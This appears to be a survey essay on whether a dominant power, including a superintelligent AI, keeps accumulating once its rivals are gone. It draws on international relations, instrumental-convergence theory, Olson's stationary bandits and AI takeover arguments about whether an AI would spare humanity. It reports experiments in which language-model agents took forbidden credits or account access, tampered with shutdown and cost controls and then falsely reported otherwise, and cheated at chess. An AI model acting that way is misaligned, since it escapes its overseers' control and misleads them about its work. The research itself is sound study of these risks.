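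In his view, American policy in the 1990s largely fitted this expectation. A 1992 Defense Department draft proposed keeping American forces so strong that no other state would consider competing, and dealing with problems that mattered to other countries so that they would not need powerful armies of their own. The United States intervened abroad mainly to reverse shocks such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, and tolerated most other changes.

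After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush adopted a much more ambitious policy. His administration held that lasting peace required all important states to be democracies, that the United States should use force to stop some threats before they developed, and that preserving the existing system was not enough. Jervis thought preventive war might be compatible with a conservative policy, but the plan to transform other countries was not.

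Part of his explanation was that the United States, without an equal to contain, could turn its attention elsewhere. The Soviet collapse also made it easy for American leaders to believe that only one model of society worked, and that this was the best time to spread it.

The other part was fear. Jervis wrote that a hegemon that has established order within its sphere "will find itself threatened by whatever is beyond its reach". Rome had no equal but never established stable frontiers. Britain's empire in Africa and Asia grew larger than its governments had intended, partly because traders' outposts were hard to protect without order in the surrounding country. Nobody had planned the whole expansion, which would answer the objection that a careful ruler would consider all the burdens in advance. But competition with other European states also drove Britain's expansion, so its empire is not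 a clear case of growth without rivals.

Jervis argued that the United States' frontier was ideological, with undemocratic countries beyond it. A state with interests everywhere can also lose something almost anywhere. He thought China could not become an equal in the foreseeable future, but that its influence would still intrude on an American order that extended to China's borders. He also gave a psychological reason. Once the largest threats are gone, people have little to compare the remaining ones with, so terrorism could seem comparable to the Cold War.

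His argument extends to international law. A hegemon that polices the world wants to do things that it forbids to others, so it has reason to resist laws that bind everybody, even though legal rules tend to preserve the order it dominates. Jervis thought this explained why the Bush administration claimed a right to preventive war for itself alone and rejected the International Criminal Court, which might have prosecuted American soldiers.

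Jervis (2009), in *Unipolarity*, argued that no state or plausible coalition could threaten the leading state's core security, but that not everything it valued was safe. More power might therefore add almost nothing to its chance of survival, even though it still had a great deal to protect. Jervis also rejected Waltz's expectation that other states would unite against the leading state, at least as a prediction of the standard theory. If he was right, outside resistance might stay weak for a long time.

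Dominance alone does not easily explain the timing. The United States had no equal from 1991, yet by Jervis's own account its policy stayed conservative for about ten years. He also attributed the change to the September 11 attacks, Bush's religious convictions and an American tradition of trying to remake other societies. Dominance may have mattered mainly because it made an ambitious response to the attacks feasible. Others dispute that policy changed sharply. Waltz counted the enlargement of NATO in the 1990s as expansion, and Layne thought Bush's strategy continued one that American leaders had followed since the 1940s.

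In a later book version of *Unipolarity*, Jervis asked how the system would work if the dominant state were Nazi Germany or Stalin's Soviet Union. He expected major differences, but thought that even a benign state would be hard to restrain. In 2006 he had been less sure that it could keep up the effort. He predicted that allies would be slow to cooperate, and that Americans would stop supporting the spread of democracy if it proved costly and produced hostile governments.

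## The view that the drive comes from goals and not from rivals

Someone who wants to cure a disease needs laboratories whether or not anyone else is looking for the cure. Such an agent accumulates resources to use them for its goal, so losing its last rival should leave most of its drive intact.

AI theorists have taken this view furthest, because a machine's goals need not resemble a person's. Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, which he calls the *orthogonality thesis*. A very intelligent machine's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on one beach. If he is right, how people behave after defeating their rivals is weak evidence of how a machine would behave.

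### Why a lone superintelligence might want more than a planet

People gather far more than they need to live on. Bostrom thinks they do much of this for social reasons, because wealth brings status, mates, friends and influence. But he calls it "entirely unwarranted" to infer that a superintelligence with nobody to impress or outdo would settle for enough computing power to run its own mind, and perhaps a virtual world to go with it.

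He begins by arguing that an agent with mature technology can turn matter and energy into almost anything, including computers that let it think faster or for longer, living beings, and whole simulated civilisations. It can also build backup systems and defences. Projects like these could easily use up more than one planet.

His next reason is that expansion would take very few of the agent's resources. A *von Neumann probe* is a spacecraft that repairs and copies itself. An agent that could build one would need to launch only one successful probe to settle a large part of the observable universe over time, if that part were uninhabited. Because one launch would be enough, expansion could be worthwhile even if the agent valued the extra resources only slightly.

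Bostrom thinks that even an agent that cared only about its home planet would have reason to harvest resources from the rest of the cosmos. It could use them to build computers that work out better ways of using the planet, and ever stronger defences to protect it. The benefit of extra resources would fall steeply, but he expects new resources to keep getting easier to obtain, so the agent might never stop accumulating.

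Impatience would not stop the expansion either. An agent that heavily discounts the future puts little value today on both what a probe launched in 100 million years would collect and the resources needed to launch it. It discounts both by the same factor, so its impatience hardly changes whether the launch is worthwhile.

The argument about defences is weaker than the others for a singleton that is sure it has no rivals, since it would need protection from asteroids but not from invaders. The arguments about computation and construction do not depend on any threat, so they would still apply without rivals.

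### What Bostrom concedes

Bostrom also lists five reasons why a singleton might leave a technology undeveloped:

- It may foresee no use for the technology.
- Development may cost more than the technology is worth, especially to an agent that cares little about the future.
- The singleton may have a final value that forbids it.
- The technology may endanger the singleton's own stability, as easily made weapons would help rebels against a world government. The economist Joshua Gans has raised a similar worry about sub-agents that an AI might create to gather power for it.
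- The singleton may have bound itself earlier not to develop it.

He adds that some present reasons for developing technology, such as unwanted arms races, would not apply to a singleton. He agrees on that point with those who think rivalry creates the drive, but treats arms races as only one motive among many.

He also accepts that rivals can hold expansion back. If competitors have already taken the accessible resources, a latecomer may have nothing left to colonise. He says nobody yet fully understands the strategic questions facing an agent that isn't sure whether other superintelligences exist.

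His most important concession for firms and states is that agents without the technology to expand easily, or to turn raw matter into something useful, may find further acquisition not worth the resources it takes. Every present company and government is in that position. The argument for unlimited acquisition therefore depends on technology that makes expansion very easy, as well as on goals, and it applies much better to a future singleton than to Microsoft or the United States.

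### An agent that wants 32 paperclips

A goal is *satiable* if more resources stop helping to achieve it after some point, and *unbounded* if they never do. Even a goal that sounds satiable, such as making exactly 32 paperclips, might be unbounded. Bostrom points out that an agent with this goal could never be completely certain that it had met the specification, so it might keep testing the paperclips, and keep acquiring resources for more tests, as long as it had nothing better to do.

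Suppose success is worth 1 to the agent, the chance of an undetected error starts at 0.1, and each check cuts this chance tenfold. The first check lowers it to 0.01, so that check is worth 0.09. The next is worth 0.009, the third 0.0009 and the fourth 0.00009. If each check uses resources that the agent values at 0.0005, the agent checks three times and stops. It would never stop if checks used no resources.

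Costs could also fall as the agent goes along. What happens then depends on how fast they fall:

| Cost of a check | Number of checks |
|---|---|
| Always 0.0005 | 3 |
| Starts at 0.0005 and halves each time | 4 |
| Starts at 0.0005 and falls tenfold each time | No limit |
| Always 0 | No limit |

Whether the goal is satiable in practice therefore depends on the cost of acquisition. Low costs alone would not keep the agent going for long. If each check cost a billionth as much, the agent would make 12 checks instead of three. It would go on forever only if costs were zero or kept falling at least as fast as the benefits. Bostrom assumes costs would keep falling but gives no reason to think they would fall that fast.

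An agent with an unbounded goal, by contrast, never stops if each new paperclip adds 0.001 to its utility and making one subtracts 0.0005, even though the effort per paperclip never falls. Eliminating a rival removes an obstacle, but the agent still has the same reason to continue. If a rival's defeat makes resources easier to get, the 32-paperclip agent runs one or two more checks and then stops again.

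### Theorems about keeping options open

Stephen Omohundro made an earlier, informal case for instrumental convergence in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources "unless explicitly counteracted". Later researchers tried to prove a similar claim.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), modelled a world divided into regions. At each step an agent decides how to use its resources across the regions, and some uses produce more resources. An agent that doesn't care what happens in a region still has reason to extract its resources if extraction yields more than it uses up and the agent can use the gains elsewhere. This result supports Bostrom's argument, but it depends on particular rules for how resources produce more resources. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial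 agents pursue power by default?*, objects that we can't learn much about a wide range of situations from results with such specific assumptions.

Alexander Turner and colleagues started from a more general model in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Their agent moves between states of the world, each of which gives it some reward, and tries to collect as much reward as possible. Later rewards count for less.

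In a simple example of their reasoning, an agent can either let itself be shut down or enter a room where it can settle in one of two places. That makes three possible final states. If we know nothing about the agent's goals, each state is equally likely to be its favorite, so it should enter the room two times out of three. With ten places in the room, it should enter ten times out of eleven.

Turner and colleagues proved a general version. If one action leaves open every kind of future that another does, and perhaps more, it is best under at least as many ways of reassigning rewards to states. Shutdown leaves only one future open, so most reward assignments favour avoiding it. They conjectured, but did not prove, that agents that value the future almost as much as the present would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

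Each of these models has a single decision-maker, and anyone else is part of its environment. Any reason the agent has for gathering resources or keeping options open therefore doesn't require a competitor. If the theorems apply to real agents, those reasons would remain after the last rival was defeated.

### Valuable to have or rational to pursue

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow argues that something can be valuable to have without being rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help him with his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money. A machine whose only goal was to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would have no reason to hoard resources first, because that would delay the milk.

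He then asks what a perfectly rational agent would choose if its desires were drawn at random. In a one-off decision, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of two acts, even if one of them brings in resources. With more options or several steps, he finds that the agent is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards acts that allow it more choices later. These biases can be slight. In one of his examples, the agent chooses among three acts with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 percent.

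The bias towards later choices comes from the same kind of counting as in Turner's theorem. If an agent in a game sees a different prize on each of ten days and can take only one, the first prize has a one in ten chance of being its favourite, so nine times out of ten it should wait.

But Gallow denies that this is a bias towards power or even survival. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Roulette allows more choices later, so an agent with random desires that can commit itself to a plan will probably play. He also suggests that a future without humans might contain fewer choices, because other agents tend to force more decisions.

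Some people have answered that resources would cost a superintelligence much less than they cost a person. Gallow replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming low costs means assuming something about the superintelligence's desires, which the orthogonality thesis doesn't justify.

His reply only partly answers Bostrom's argument about probes. If a probe made from one ton of metal eventually brings in a million tons, any agent that wants metal gains by launching it. But an agent might have no use for metal, or might dislike launching probes. The argument works for goals that are easier to achieve with more matter, energy or computation. Many goals people might give a machine are of this type, but a goal picked at random from all imaginable goals might not be.

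### When power is nearly absolute

Tarsney defends part of the thesis. He measures power by the *lotteries* (sets of possible outcomes, each with a probability) an agent can choose between. If one position offers every lottery that another does, plus others, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the position widens the range in every direction, so that the agent can improve on any lottery in the smaller range, almost every agent will choose it. Money, energy and computing power roughly fit this description, though he admits that treating them this way idealises a good deal.

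Gallow warned that it is easy to define power so that its value becomes trivial. Tarsney answers that his results have a practical consequence, which is that an agent may make sacrifices or take risks to gain power.

Suppose an agent values one outcome at 1 and everything else, including its own ruin, at 0. While it faces a rival of equal strength, it has an even chance of getting what it wants. If a bid for power would raise that chance to 99 percent, the agent should accept up to about a 49 percent risk of ruin. Now suppose it has beaten the rival and already has a 95 percent chance. To reach 99 percent, it should now accept a risk of only about 4 percent. In this example the agent's goal stays the same, but victory makes it much more cautious about seeking further power.

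Tarsney also proves that no ranking of positions by power can predict choices in every case. Suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes and can have either a veto, which rules out one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely, or a boost, which raises the chance of one outcome to 25 percent and leaves the others at about 8 percent each. An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with the rest prefers the veto, but an agent that wants one outcome and doesn't care about the rest prefers the boost, because the veto would leave its favourite at only 11 percent. Which position is more attractive therefore depends on the agent's goals.

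This problem disappears if an agent can get *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position could be better, whatever the agent wants, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts most about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. It may predict little in a world with many powers, where seeking power is risky and can mean giving up other things, such as a private life.

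His conclusion concerns agents that might gain absolute power, and it has a different implication for an agent that already has it. Such an agent has no more power to gain. If it turned a galaxy into paperclips, it would be using its power rather than adding to it, although an observer would still see it accumulating.

### From some power to all of it

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) criticises the inference that agents who pursue some power would try to take all of it. He separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Most people want money, but few rob banks and very few try to rule the world. He thinks this is partly because people have several goals and care about what happens to others.

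He makes three objections to the argument from Turner's theorem. One is that an agent may resist being switched off without wanting control over humanity, although an agent that wanted such control would probably resist too.

Another objection is a thought experiment in which the agent's designers, instead of shutting it down, offer it "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep in different ways, that it can never leave. If Dreamland has 100 states and the room outside has ten, the counting argument implies that the agent should enter Dreamland 100 times out of 110. One could reply that a clever agent would see that the states are much alike, but then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, which also undermines the original argument about shutdown.

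Thorstad's remaining objection is that the reassigned goals may never have been likely. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers on paper is easy, but he could not easily have grown up with the swapped values. A trained AI's goals also depend on how it learned them.

This last objection most weakens predictions about an agent whose goals nobody knows. It doesn't weaken the broader view that the drive comes from goals, since it makes the agent's actual goals more important. Tarsney likewise says he has not shown that real AI systems will have anything like random goals.

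Thorstad is less convincing about language models. He thinks they understand instructions too well to pursue a badly specified goal regardless of the harm. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for good moral reasons. But a model's answer in conversation is weak evidence of what it will do when it has a task and tools and meets an obstacle.

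### What language-model agents take

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven tasks in simulated computer systems. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that would usually help. In one, the agent had to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall, and could take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, it had to submit a training job before a deadline, and could use an account with special access that it had not been assigned. In some tasks, the agent could tamper with shutdown controls. Each model ran eight versions of each task three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

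The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Other results depended on the version of the task:

| Version of the task | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
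| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |

Telling the agents that success was critical did not change the rate. The difference between the last two rows suggests that the models took things because they were useful for the task, not because they liked acquiring them. In one run with the official procedure blocked, GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and transferred exactly 500. GPT-5.5, with the same problem, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

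These agents behaved as if their goals could be fully satisfied, but the tasks were short and had a definite end, so the experiment can't show what the same models would do with an open-ended goal and years to pursue it. It also shows why interviewing models is unreliable. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro modified the controls that limited costs and then reported that it had not bypassed them.

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) came closer to testing whether models stop when they have enough. Some of its tasks had a target, so that too much of something was undesirable, as with body temperature. Others required a model to balance several objectives. Over long runs, the models occasionally stopped balancing and pursued a single objective without limit. In Bostrom's argument, an agent keeps acquiring because more resources serve its goal, but these models continued when their goal gave them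 no reason to. A satiable goal may therefore not be enough to make an agent stop.

Survival is another goal that Bostrom expects many agents to share, and he thinks more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise the instrumental reasons for such goals. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes a simulation in which agents had to cross a lethal zone to complete a task. GPT-4o and three smaller models completed it only a third of the time, whereas GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always did. The more capable models protected themselves less, although survival has little instrumental value to an agent with no goal beyond the task.

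Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, changed what agents valued while keeping them in competition. They put 25 GPT-4o agents in a community with three factories. Each agent needed about one unit of resources a day to survive. The factories could together produce at most 25 units, and only with more than 25 workers, so at the start there was not quite enough for everyone. Agents could explore, share information, give resources away or attack one another.

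When the researchers instructed the agents not to value benevolence, the population quickly collapsed. When they made the agents value power more, the population stayed low. They also observed deception and power-seeking. The factories and the starting number of competitors were the same, so goals clearly affected how the agents behaved. But the experiment was not designed to show what a sole survivor would do, because each agent always began with 24 others.

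Other studies vary how much pressure an agent is under. *MemeEconomy* (2026) measures how much more often agents make harmful choices when their financial survival is at stake than when it isn't. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on scheming by AI systems, describes an experiment in which agents played every game of chess against a very strong program. They occasionally cheated by changing the positions of the pieces, especially after being told they could not win by normal play.

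No published experiment appears to have varied whether a language-model agent has rivals while keeping its task and resources the same. A direct test would give an agent a task that needs a known amount of resources, remove its competitors halfway through some runs, and count how much the agent takes beyond that amount.

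## What a ruler without rivals leaves to those it rules

People plant less when they expect to lose their harvest, so a dominant agent that lives off other people's work has a reason to leave them part of what they produce. That reason is stronger if no rival can take what it leaves. It doesn't apply to an ore deposit, which holds the same metal whoever owns it.

### Roving and stationary bandits

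In the 1920s, warlords ruled much of China and taxed their subjects heavily. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, was known for hunting down bandits and defeated the sizeable army of a roving bandit called White Wolf. Most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the bandits, even though the bandits eventually left and he kept taxing them. The economist Mancur Olson set out to explain why in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993).

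*Roving bandits* move from village to village. If they leave a family half its grain, the next gang will take the rest, so they might as well take everything. Villagers who expect this produce little, and soon there is little to steal. A *stationary bandit* has driven the other thieves out and stays. His subjects plant some of the grain he leaves them, and he will get a share of the next harvest too. Olson called this stake in his subjects' output an encompassing interest. It gives the ruler a reason to tax at a steady rate, protect his subjects from other thieves, and pay for things that make them more productive.

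Suppose subjects produce 100 a year when untaxed, and 1 less for every percentage point of tax. At 50 percent they produce 50 and the ruler collects 25. At 80 percent they produce only 20 and he collects 16. A ruler who wants as much revenue as possible therefore stops at 50 percent. Since he gets half of any extra output, he will also spend money on irrigation or roads until one more unit of spending adds only 2 to his subjects' output.

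A ruler without rivals leaves his subjects better off than they would be under roving bandits, but he raises taxes until any further increase would reduce his revenue. Olson thought the Bourbon kings of France and the Habsburg kings of Spain collected as much as they could. Revenue maximization does not explain why other rulers, such as the emperors of unified China, took less.

A ruler who also earns income in the market would take less. McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, proved that a ruling majority with its own market income redistributes less to itself than an autocrat does, and nothing if it earns a large enough share of the country's income. In the example, a group that keeps all the tax and also earns a third of the country's income would set the rate at 25 percent, while a group that earns half would set it at zero because it would lose as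 much from lower output as it gained from the tax.

### Why security matters

A ruler has an encompassing interest only if he expects to stay. Olson pointed out that an autocrat who cares only about the coming year gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it will yield that year, repudiating his debts and printing money. A rival who might overthrow the ruler therefore makes him greedier towards his subjects, and eliminating that rival should make him gentler. Sallust thought the opposite happened in Rome after the fall of Carthage.

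But an autocrat who has beaten every rival may still plan only for the short term, for example if he is old and has no heir. He can promise never to confiscate property, but no court can hold him to it, so his subjects may invest less even if he means it. Olson thought this was why autocracies rarely do well economically for more than a generation or two.

The theory also assumes that the ruler wants revenue. In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), the economist Tyler Cowen doubted that Stalin and Mao behaved like profit-maximisers. Both were about as secure as dictators get, yet they pursued farm policies that led to famines that killed millions of their subjects. An encompassing interest means that a ruler loses revenue from such policies, but it doesn't stop one who wants something else more or is badly wrong about what will raise output.

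### Armed groups in eastern Congo

The theory is hard to test on history because few states recorded their own beginnings. More recent cases come from the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the central government lost control of large areas in the 1990s and armed groups began to tax and govern them. Sánchez de la Sierra (2018), in *On the Origins of the State*, reconstructed what these groups did each year from 1995 to 2013 in 239 villages and at 411 mining sites. Surveyors spent a week in each village, interviewed households, and compared their findings with the accounts of residents who knew its history.

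He then looked at how the groups responded to two rises in world prices. In 2000 the coming launch of the PlayStation 2 set off a rush for coltan, an ore used in electronics, and the price of coltan rose from $90 to $590 per kilogram. Gold rose sharply after 2006. Porters carry coltan out of the mines in bags of up to 75 kilograms, which are easy to tax, but a miner's daily output of gold weighs a few grams and is easy to hide.

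When coltan became more valuable, armed groups settled at the coltan mines, taxed the output and provided protection. Doubling the coltan price raised an index of these activities by 0.16 standard deviations. When gold became more valuable, they settled in the villages where miners' families lived, and taxed work permits and food markets instead. Doubling the gold price raised the index in those villages by 0.33 standard deviations. Like Olson's bandits, they settled where they could expect a steady income. They also fought each other for the best places. In 2000 the share of coltan areas that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points, compared with 25 points for gold areas.

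Whether villagers benefited depended on who ruled them. Sánchez de la Sierra measured welfare by cattle purchases, weddings, and the number of people moving in. Compared with villages without a stationary bandit, welfare was 0.24 standard deviations higher under militias and 0.32 higher under members of the Congolese army, who ran protection rackets of their own. It was no higher under groups with outside origins, such as those linked to Rwanda. These comparisons could mislead if some groups chose villages that were about to prosper. But when he used a 2003 peace agreement that made many groups withdraw, he again found a benefit from militias and no robust benefit from outsiders.

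All the groups taxed people and provided some security. Sánchez de la Sierra attributes the difference to militias and the army putting some weight on the population's welfare. If he is right, self-interest is enough to make a ruler tax and protect people, but may not be enough to leave them better off overall.

*On the Ends of the State* (Henn, Mugaruka et al., 2021) used the same data to test whether security restrains a ruler. By 2009 the FDLR, a brutal armed group descended from forces that took part in the Rwandan genocide, controlled nearly all of a chiefdom the size of Rhode Island. It ran courts and a tax administration and rarely pillaged. It had weak ties to the population, so affection is unlikely to explain its restraint. A village brought in about $500 a year in poll taxes and about $83 from pillage.

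That year 30,000 Congolese and United Nations soldiers drove the FDLR into a nearby forest. The group could no longer tax the villages, but the army was too weak to keep it from raiding them. Its pillaging rose by 350 percent in those villages and did not change elsewhere. One former fighter said that people pillage "because they know they cannot stay".

The increase started from a low level, and only 18 of the 239 villages had been under the group's rule. Still, Henn and colleagues found that retaliation, fighting with the army and a change in the group's national strategy could not explain the result. In a later version, *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, they report that pillaging did not increase when the state negotiated with rebels instead, though the negotiations encouraged new rebel groups to form.

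The evidence that insecurity makes armed rulers plunder is therefore fairly good. But all of these groups had rivals, so the studies can't show how a completely secure ruler would behave.

### A superintelligence that taxes

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), the economist Henry Thompson applied Olson's argument to an AI that does not value human welfare, wants resources that people produce, and is too strong for anyone to punish or escape. Such an AI can plunder people once or tax them every year.

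Let S be the loot from plundering everything now, s what it can take in each later year from people who have lost their reason to produce, and T the yearly tax. The discount factor δ is how much the AI values something next year compared with the same thing today. Taxing forever is worth T/(1 − δ), and plundering is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good if

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, δ must be at least 60/90, or about 0.67, for the AI to tax rather than plunder. An AI that values next year's resources at 90 percent of this year's would tax, and one that values them at half would plunder.

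The formula can also include Olson's point about security. If the AI might lose control each year and get nothing afterwards, future income is worth less to it, just as if it were less patient. For an AI with a δ of 0.9, the results are:

| Yearly chance of losing control | Effective δ | Value of taxing | Value of plundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 400 | 190 |
| 10 percent | 0.81 | 211 | 143 |
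| 30 percent | 0.63 | 108 | 117 |

A long life makes it possible for an agent to wait, but its patience also depends on how much it values the distant future. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan, but an AI could last for a million years and still prefer resources now.

Thompson does not think people would do well even under a patient AI. In his ranking, people are best off when they can punish an AI for stealing, worse off when several AIs are too strong to punish but people can move between them, and worse off still under a single AI with no rivals. He notes that slavery would fit the last case. The AI would feed, educate and give medical care to its slaves if that raised their output.

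Rivals therefore affect subjects in two opposite ways. A rival who might replace the ruler shortens his horizon and makes him take more, as the FDLR did after 2009, but he takes less if his subjects can flee to a rival. Thompson's equations don't show how much less, because he takes the size of the tax as given. In the earlier example, a ruler charging 50 percent would have to lower his rate if his subjects could easily move to a neighbour who charged 20.

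### When the land is worth more than the people

Thompson's result depends on the AI wanting what people produce. He defends this with *comparative advantage*, the principle that trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at producing everything. A superintelligence might make zinc more efficiently than people do, but its computing power could be worth more when used to design spacecraft, so it would leave zinc production to them.

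In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) argues that this principle offers much less protection than people think. In his example, one country makes both hot dogs and buns faster than another, and trade still saves labour for both. The faster country needs 25 hours instead of 26, and the slower one 45 instead of 50. But this calculation depends on both countries continuing to exist. It doesn't show that the faster country gains more from trading with the slower one than from taking its land. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but for many, that work was no longer worth the cost of their feed.

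Thompson assumes that s is smaller than T, so plunder ruins future income. Suppose instead that the AI can clear people off their land and use machines to get 50 a year from it. It then gets 100 now and 50 a year, compared with 40 a year from taxing, so it does better by clearing the land however much it values the future, and it gains more the more patient it is.

Thompson considers an AI that needs nothing from people, and suggests that people could bribe it to limit the damage it does to them. A bribe would work only if people had something the AI wanted, and he has just supposed that it can do without what they produce.

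Yudkowsky disputes the hope that such an AI would leave Earth alone because the solar system has so much else to offer. He argues that sparing Earth would still mean giving up a little energy. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors would lose that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford to. This argument assumes that the AI always has a use for more energy, as the instrumental convergence thesis suggests.

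In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) adds that an AI with no rivals might still see its subjects as a threat, because people who have built one superintelligence could build another to rival it. He thinks killing them would be easier than watching them forever. Removing people would then have security value in the five-term sum, even if their land were worthless.

### Whether slight concern would be enough

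The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano answered an earlier version of this argument in a comment on Soares's post. He guessed that an AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing everyone. Keeping Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month. Guarding against human rebellion would also take very few of an advanced civilisation's resources.

Christiano argued that when the stakes are this small, even a very weak preference about people would decide the matter. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend more than that on preserving the environment, honouring gods they doubt exist, and treating fictional characters well. An AI formed by a messy training process might care a similarly small amount about the civilisation that built it. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at around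 50 percent, rather than 99.

Yudkowsky's example is compatible with much of this. He writes that Arnault could easily spend $77, and that what matters is whether he wants to. He also calculates that 800 gigawatts, a fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth, would power every human body. He and Christiano mainly disagree about whether an AI would want to use the energy that way.

Christiano's reply assumes that the AI's values include some concern for people as they are, and that no stronger preference conflicts with it. By the same reasoning, a slight dislike of humans could be fatal. Christiano lists this among the dangers, along with a wish to turn Earth in particular into a data centre. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans. But he thinks it might then replace humans with an improved imitation, much as people who care about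 nature might redesign it to end the suffering of wild animals. He thinks getting an AI to care even slightly about actual people is almost as hard as aligning it completely.

Christiano thinks the most likely danger is conflict between AI systems. An AI at war might wreck Earth's climate or seize people's resources to gain a few days on its enemy, whereas an AI with no enemies loses almost nothing by waiting. He therefore sees rivalry as the greater threat to people, while Thompson sees it as a protection. They disagree because Thompson has in mind AIs that must attract people to get their output, while Christiano has in mind AIs that are trying to defeat each other and have people in their way.

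### Restraint towards subjects and expansion elsewhere

A ruler who leaves his subjects enough to live on may still want more. Olson's bandit settles down because he gets more by taxing than he did by roving. He can spend the money as he likes, and Olson thought that most of what autocrats cost society came from "their appetites for military power, international prestige, and larger domains" rather than from their palaces.

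Restraint can even increase the drive to accumulate. Suppose each province offers a ruler the same choice as in Thompson's example, and the ruler has a δ of 0.9 and no fear of losing control. A new province is worth 190 to him if he knows only how to plunder and 400 if he knows how to tax, so a ruler who can tax should be willing to give up more than twice as much to conquer it. His new subjects may still be better off than if he had plundered them.

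An AI might not need its subjects at all, so it could combine restraint and expansion more completely. If Christiano is right about how few resources sparing humanity would require, the AI could leave Earth to humanity and still take almost everything else within reach.

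## Whether a dominant firm's rivals are ever gone

Arrow's monopolist gained little from an invention because no other firm could make one, but few dominant firms are that safe. People who expect a winner to ease off tend to assume that its rivals are gone for good, whereas Layne, who expected a hegemon to keep expanding, assumed that it would always have potential rivals. Economists have worked out in some detail how a potential rival changes a dominant firm's incentives, and they have data from several industries to compare with the theory.

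### Paying to keep an invention from a newcomer

In *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982), Richard Gilbert and David Newbery asked what happens if a newcomer could also get the invention. In the earlier example, demand is P = 100 − Q and the invention cuts the cost per unit from 60 to 50. A monopolist with no threat of entry would see its profit rise from 400 to 625, so it would pay up to 225 for the invention.

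Now suppose a newcomer will get the patent if the monopolist doesn't. The newcomer would undercut the monopolist and earn about 400, and the monopolist would earn nothing. The patent is therefore worth about 400 to the newcomer but 625 to the monopolist, so the monopolist would outbid the newcomer for it.

This is *preemption*, investing or buying to keep a potential rival out. It works because a single firm earns more from a market than two competing firms earn together. The dominant firm loses this advantage when an invention cuts costs very sharply. If the new method cut the cost to 10, either firm would earn 2,025 with the patent and nothing without it, so neither could outbid the other.

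Preemption can pay even when the winner has no use for the invention. Suppose the newcomer could patent a different method that costs 65 per unit, more than the monopolist's own, and that each firm would choose how much to sell given what the other sells, rather than undercutting the other down to cost. The newcomer would then sell 10 units and the monopolist 15, at a price of 75, and they would earn 100 and 225. Entry would cost the monopolist 175 of its 400, which is more than the 100 the newcomer would earn, so the monopolist should outbid the newcomer and leave the patent unused. In the five-term sum, that patent has a security value of 175 and no use value.

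A later survey, *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006), lists three conditions the argument needs. The highest spender must be nearly certain of winning, the patent must give perfect protection, and there must be no other way into the market. The last condition is hard to meet. If the newcomer could choose among four methods that each cost 50 to patent, the monopolist would have to spend 200 to protect 175, so it would do better to let the newcomer in.

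The monopolist must also be unable to buy the patent afterwards. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly"*, pointed out that if firms can sell patents, the more efficient inventor always wins the race. Suppose the newcomer can develop the 50-per-unit method for 300 and the monopolist needs 500. The monopolist would rather pay 500 than lose its market, but if it lets the newcomer develop the method and then buys the patent for 450, it saves 50 and the newcomer makes 150 instead of 100. The monopoly survives either way, but in Salant's version the dominant firm does less research and buys more patents.

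### When nobody knows who will succeed

Unlike an auction, research may go years without a winner, and the monopolist keeps its old profit in the meantime. Reinganum (1983), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, assumed that spending raises a firm's chance of a discovery without guaranteeing it. She found that if the invention is big enough to make the old method worthless, the monopolist spends less than its challenger, because its own success would end a profit that might otherwise have lasted longer.

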